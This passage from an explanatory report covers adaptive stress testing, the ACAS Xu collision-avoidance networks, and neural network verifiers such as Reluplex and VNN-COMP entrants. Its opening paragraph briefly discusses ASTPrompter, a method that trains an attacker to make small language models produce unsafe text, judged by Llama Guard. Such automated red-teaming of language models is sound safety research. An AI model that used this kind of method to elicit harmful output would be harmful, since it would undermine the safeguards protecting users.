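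"Likely" has a different meaning in ASTPrompter than in the aircraft work, though. The aircraft probabilities came from a model fitted to radar tracks of real flights, while ASTPrompter's come from the model under test, which may assign a high probability to a sentence no user would ever write. The reward also averages over the length of the text and trades likelihood against unsafety, so the highest-scoring text isn't necessarily the most likely failure. The study used Llama Guard both to train the attacker and to judge the results, so some successes may reflect Llama Guard's mistakes. The study also attacked small models without safety tuning, so its success rates are weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026.

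Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports a project led by Kochenderfer to build an automated AST framework for evaluating language models. The project's page lists no publications and does not link ASTPrompter to the grant, so no published result can be clearly credited to the project.

### Use outside the lab

Some papers mention AST without using it. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, for example, cites the work on aircraft, cars and language models but runs no new test. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) applies the method to driving problems that lack a good probability model of the other road users, and uses experts' judgments about which situations are critical to guide the search. Peter Du and Katherine Driggs-Campbell, who wrote the paper, had already published on AST with Corso and Kochenderfer, so this is a case of collaborators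 using the method.

The clearest use of adaptive stress testing outside Stanford is in shipping. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used it to test a ship's collision avoidance system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the research institute SINTEF and DNV, a company that certifies ships. There may be a personal link, since Ole Mengshoel, one of Lee's co-authors, was at the same university, but he did not co-write the ship study.

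The algorithm steers two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, with limits on how sharply the route can bend. It does not have access to the simulator's full state, so its neural network retains information from earlier observations. Over five training runs, it caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations. Each run took about five and a half days on 64 processor cores.

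The system under test was deliberately simple. It could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about in advance. When they changed its avoidance turn from starboard to port, the trained algorithm's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After retraining on both versions, it reached 55%. A search policy trained on one version of a system can therefore miss most of the failures it could find in the next, which matters if a company wants to reuse the policy after every software update.

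Sitorus and colleagues also changed the reward. They replaced the probability of each disturbance with one term that favours smooth routes and another that favours steering towards the ship under test. They chose the bell curve in the smoothness term themselves rather than fitting it to real traffic. The study therefore applies AST's structure, but the collisions it found are not the most likely ones in any measured sense. The researchers also compared three learning algorithms only with each other, so the results don't show how much any of them improves on random simulation.

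### No guarantees, and a choice of rivals

AST can't show that a system is safe. Katz and colleagues say that stress testing gives no guarantees, while formal methods can give them under stated assumptions. Lee and colleagues found no near collision from 82 of their two-aircraft starting positions, but they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Tree search approaches the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but this is little help to someone who can do only 2,000 runs.

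A proof about a large system often requires a simplified model, which may leave out the fault, while adaptive stress testing (AST) can run the actual software. This is a good reason to use both proofs and AST, but an AST search that finds no failures still isn't evidence of a very low failure rate.

The results also depend on the simulator. The ACAS X tests assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so they could not reveal failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. They also left out early alerts about nearby aircraft, which made sudden manoeuvres look more common than they are. Engineers can catch some of these errors by replaying a failure and judging whether it is realistic, but this doesn't reveal failures that the simulator can't produce.

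Other tools were searching for failures before AST. Many use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, such as "the aircraft are never too close". A tool such as S-TaLiRo computes a number called robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the statement and negative if it violates it, and then looks for the lowest value. For a near mid-air collision, robustness can be the minimum over the whole run of

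max(horizontal distance − 500, vertical distance − 100)

with distances in feet. If two aircraft pass at 480 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, the value is max(−20, −10) = −10. If they actually collide, it is −100. A robustness search prefers the collision, even if it requires a bizarre manoeuvre. AST counts both as failures and prefers whichever is more likely. A designer who wants to know how badly a system can fail may reasonably choose the first approach, and it has the advantage of not needing a probability model.

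The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. The lab's survey of black-box validation, by Corso and colleagues, covers optimization, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling, and treats AST as one option among many. It shows that any of these searches can include likelihood in its score. AST can also use robustness as its miss distance, but variables with large numerical values can dominate robustness, so the tester again has to choose the units carefully. By 2018 other researchers had also used reinforcement learning to minimize robustness. AST is distinguished by its goal of finding the most likely failure, and its success at that depends on how accurate its probabilities are.

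## How did collision avoidance networks become a test for neural network verification?

Stress testing can't provide proof, and the need for proof grew when Stanford researchers proposed using neural networks to replace the table in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Those networks later became a standard test for neural network verifiers, programs that prove properties of networks.

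### From a 2-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu can tell an aircraft to turn, which takes a much larger table than telling it to climb or descend. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states in areas where the scores change smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted the logic to fit on older ones, which meant less than about 120 megabytes.

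The reduced table covers 120 million states. For each one it scores five instructions: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Seven variables describe the state:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the intruder's direction
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
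- the previous instruction

Julian and colleagues trained a network to turn these seven numbers into the five scores. Ordinary training minimizes the average squared error, but the two best scores are often close together, so a small error can change the instruction. When the table's best instruction was a turn, a network trained this way chose the same turn only 72% to 74% of the time. The researchers then increased the penalty for underrating the best instruction or overrating any other, and agreement rose to between 90% and 94%. The network took up 2.4 megabytes.

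The single network also took 50 times as long to run as the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, and only one has to run for a given state. Together, the 45 networks needed about as much storage as the single network and ran slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, though it reversed its instructions slightly more often.

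An engineer can, in principle, check every entry in a table. A network also produces outputs for inputs between those entries, so a verifier checks a property over a whole region of inputs. For example, a typical property for ACAS Xu's networks, which advise turns, is that they never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within a given range of distances and speeds.

### Why even a small network is hard to check

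The networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Consider a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Bounding them separately gives a range for y of 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. But the first term can't be 2 while the second is 0, because both depend on the same x. Splitting the problem into cases gives the true range:

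- If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0, so y = x, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y always lies between 0 and 1. The split can therefore prove that y stays below 1.5, which the separate bounds can't. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, and the ACAS Xu benchmark networks have 300 ReLUs each. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

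In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz (not Sydney Katz), Barrett, David Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient on every network. They also introduced the Reluplex algorithm, which avoids most of the splitting in practice.

### How Reluplex works and what it proved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function while it searches for an input that violates the property.

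In the example above, suppose Reluplex looks for an x that makes y at least 1.5. It might begin with x = 0 and the first ReLU's output at 1.5, then raise x to 1.5 so that the two match. Now the second ReLU has an input of 0.5 and an output of 0. Correcting the output to 0.5 lowers y to 1, which is too small. If the repairs keep undoing one another, Reluplex splits on the second ReLU, finds that y can't reach 1.5 in either case, and reports that the property holds. It never has to split on the first ReLU, because x is never negative.

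For the ACAS Xu networks, the researchers had Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries in at most 93 seconds each, while Gurobi, the best general-purpose solver, solved three within the four-hour limit. Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

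The team then checked ten more realistic properties, some of them on many networks. These five show the range of results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (a low score is good) | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never output "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
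| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | Proved on 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", output that or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a mismatch, also seen in simulation, between the network and the table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous instruction. The property was wrong in that case, and a verifier can't determine whether a property is the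 right one to prove.

Much of the credit for Reluplex belongs to researchers outside SISL. Guy Katz, Barrett and Dill brought expertise in formal verification, and the algorithm manages its case splits with a technique that Barrett and three others published in 2006. Julian and Kochenderfer contributed the networks and the knowledge of collision avoidance.

### From days to seconds

Guy Katz, Julian and others followed Reluplex with a new tool, Marabou, in 2019. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

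Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives results for 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten properties from 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem.

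In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Six other tools solved at least 95% of them. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The results don't label each problem with its property, but their order and answers match the 2017 list. If the problems are in the same order, a proof that took Reluplex 50 hours took Vibecheck 8.4 seconds. Reluplex timed out on the property about strong turns, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, showing that the property is false. Some of the speedup comes from newer hardware, since Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both ran on graphics processors.

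The benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the best tools from each other. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, solved half of its problems. Researchers have responded by making harder versions. ReluSplitter, for example, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. In one new set of 50 problems based on the ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN solved all of them and the next best tool solved 40.

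These networks are tiny, with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs each, which is a fair objection to using them as a test. Verifiers now handle much larger networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But those properties only cover small changes to particular images, while an ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of flight situations. Factors other than size can also make verification hard, and the best tool solved only 38 of 60 problems in a set of difficult image classifiers.

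The networks also came from an early research prototype, not the accepted ACAS X logic, so a proof about them doesn't certify that logic, and a counterexample doesn't reveal a fault in it.

### Rounding errors can undermine a proof

A proof about real numbers may not hold on a computer, which rounds its results. Most computers calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3, and the order of the operations can change the rounding. When a network's scores for two instructions are nearly equal, an error this small can change which one it selects.

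Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating point error is a practical problem for verification. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that violate a verifier's guarantees for a trained network. They also designed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

Guy Katz and colleagues had acknowledged the weakness in 2017. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. They said these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee their correctness.

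In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed rounding each input to one of a fixed set of values before it enters the network. If the network has few inputs, a tester can then run every possible combination on the software the aircraft will use, so the check includes any rounding errors in its arithmetic. With 100 values for each of five inputs, there are 10 billion combinations, which would take under three hours to test at a million a second. The method would be impractical for a camera image with thousands of pixels, which has far too many possible combinations.

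The competition has also tightened its rules for counterexamples, whose inputs must now satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a small tolerance, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overrule another tool's claimed proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply the proof itself, which other software could presumably check.

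### From one instruction to a whole flight

Even a correct proof about a network's output doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Suppose a property requires the network to advise a turn whenever an intruder is close. A network that alternated between left and right turns would satisfy the property at every step, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

Julian and Kochenderfer therefore analyzed the closed loop in 2019, using systems inspired by ACAS X. In outline, their method works like this:

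1. Divide the possible states into small regions.
2. Use a verifier such as Reluplex to find every instruction the network might give in each region.
3. Calculate every state the aircraft could reach next, given those instructions and limits on how the two aircraft can move.
4. Repeat, and check whether any reachable state is a near mid-air collision.

They proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical instructions were safe under these assumptions. When they loosened the limits on aircraft movement, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They could restore the guarantee by reducing the penalty for alerts during optimization or by adjusting the scores during flight.

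*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reached the opposite result for the prototype that the benchmark made famous. It worked backwards from unsafe states to the encounters that lead to them, and found counterexample trajectories. The two results are compatible because Julian and Kochenderfer studied different networks and could change them to make the proof work. But the 2022 result shows that proving many of the ten benchmark properties did not guarantee that the prototype was safe.

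A worst-case analysis treats a very unlikely manoeuvre the same as a common one. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues added probabilities in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). Their method uses a verifier to find which instructions the network could give in each region, then calculates an upper bound on the chance of a collision. For example, if the network could give either of two instructions in a region, with collision risks of 1% and 3%, the method uses 3%. The bound depends on the model of how aircraft move.

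### Controllers that use cameras

These methods rely on the network having few inputs. A camera image has thousands, and nobody can specify exactly which images a camera might capture on a runway. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues used generative models to address both problems for an aircraft that steers from images as it taxis, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021).

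The team trained a second network, a generator, to produce the image the camera would capture. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing other variation in the scene. Joining the generator to the controller makes a single network with only four inputs, which existing tools can verify. They proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions.

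The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce a wet runway with glare, for example, the proof doesn't apply to that scene. The researchers recognized this problem and measured how well the generator covered real images, but good coverage of a sample doesn't prove that it covers every real image.

Other researchers have adopted the approach. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak called it the state of the art in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), and two of them turned the taxiing network into a competition benchmark. In 2026 nine tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems.

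*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), another paper from the lab, tries to make perception safer before anyone verifies it. Misjudging an intruder's position by 100 metres could cause a collision when the intruder is close, but may not matter when it is far away and flying in the other direction. Ordinary training treats both errors as equally bad because they are the same size. The paper's method calculates how much each perception error raises the risk for the whole system, then trains the network to avoid the dangerous ones. It also generates extra training data for risky situations.

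The method cut collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline system in a realistic simulation of an aircraft that uses a camera to detect and avoid other aircraft. It offers no guarantee, and the paper recommends further testing before deployment. The method also assumes that perception errors depend only on the current state, which rules out many systems that track an intruder by combining several images over time.
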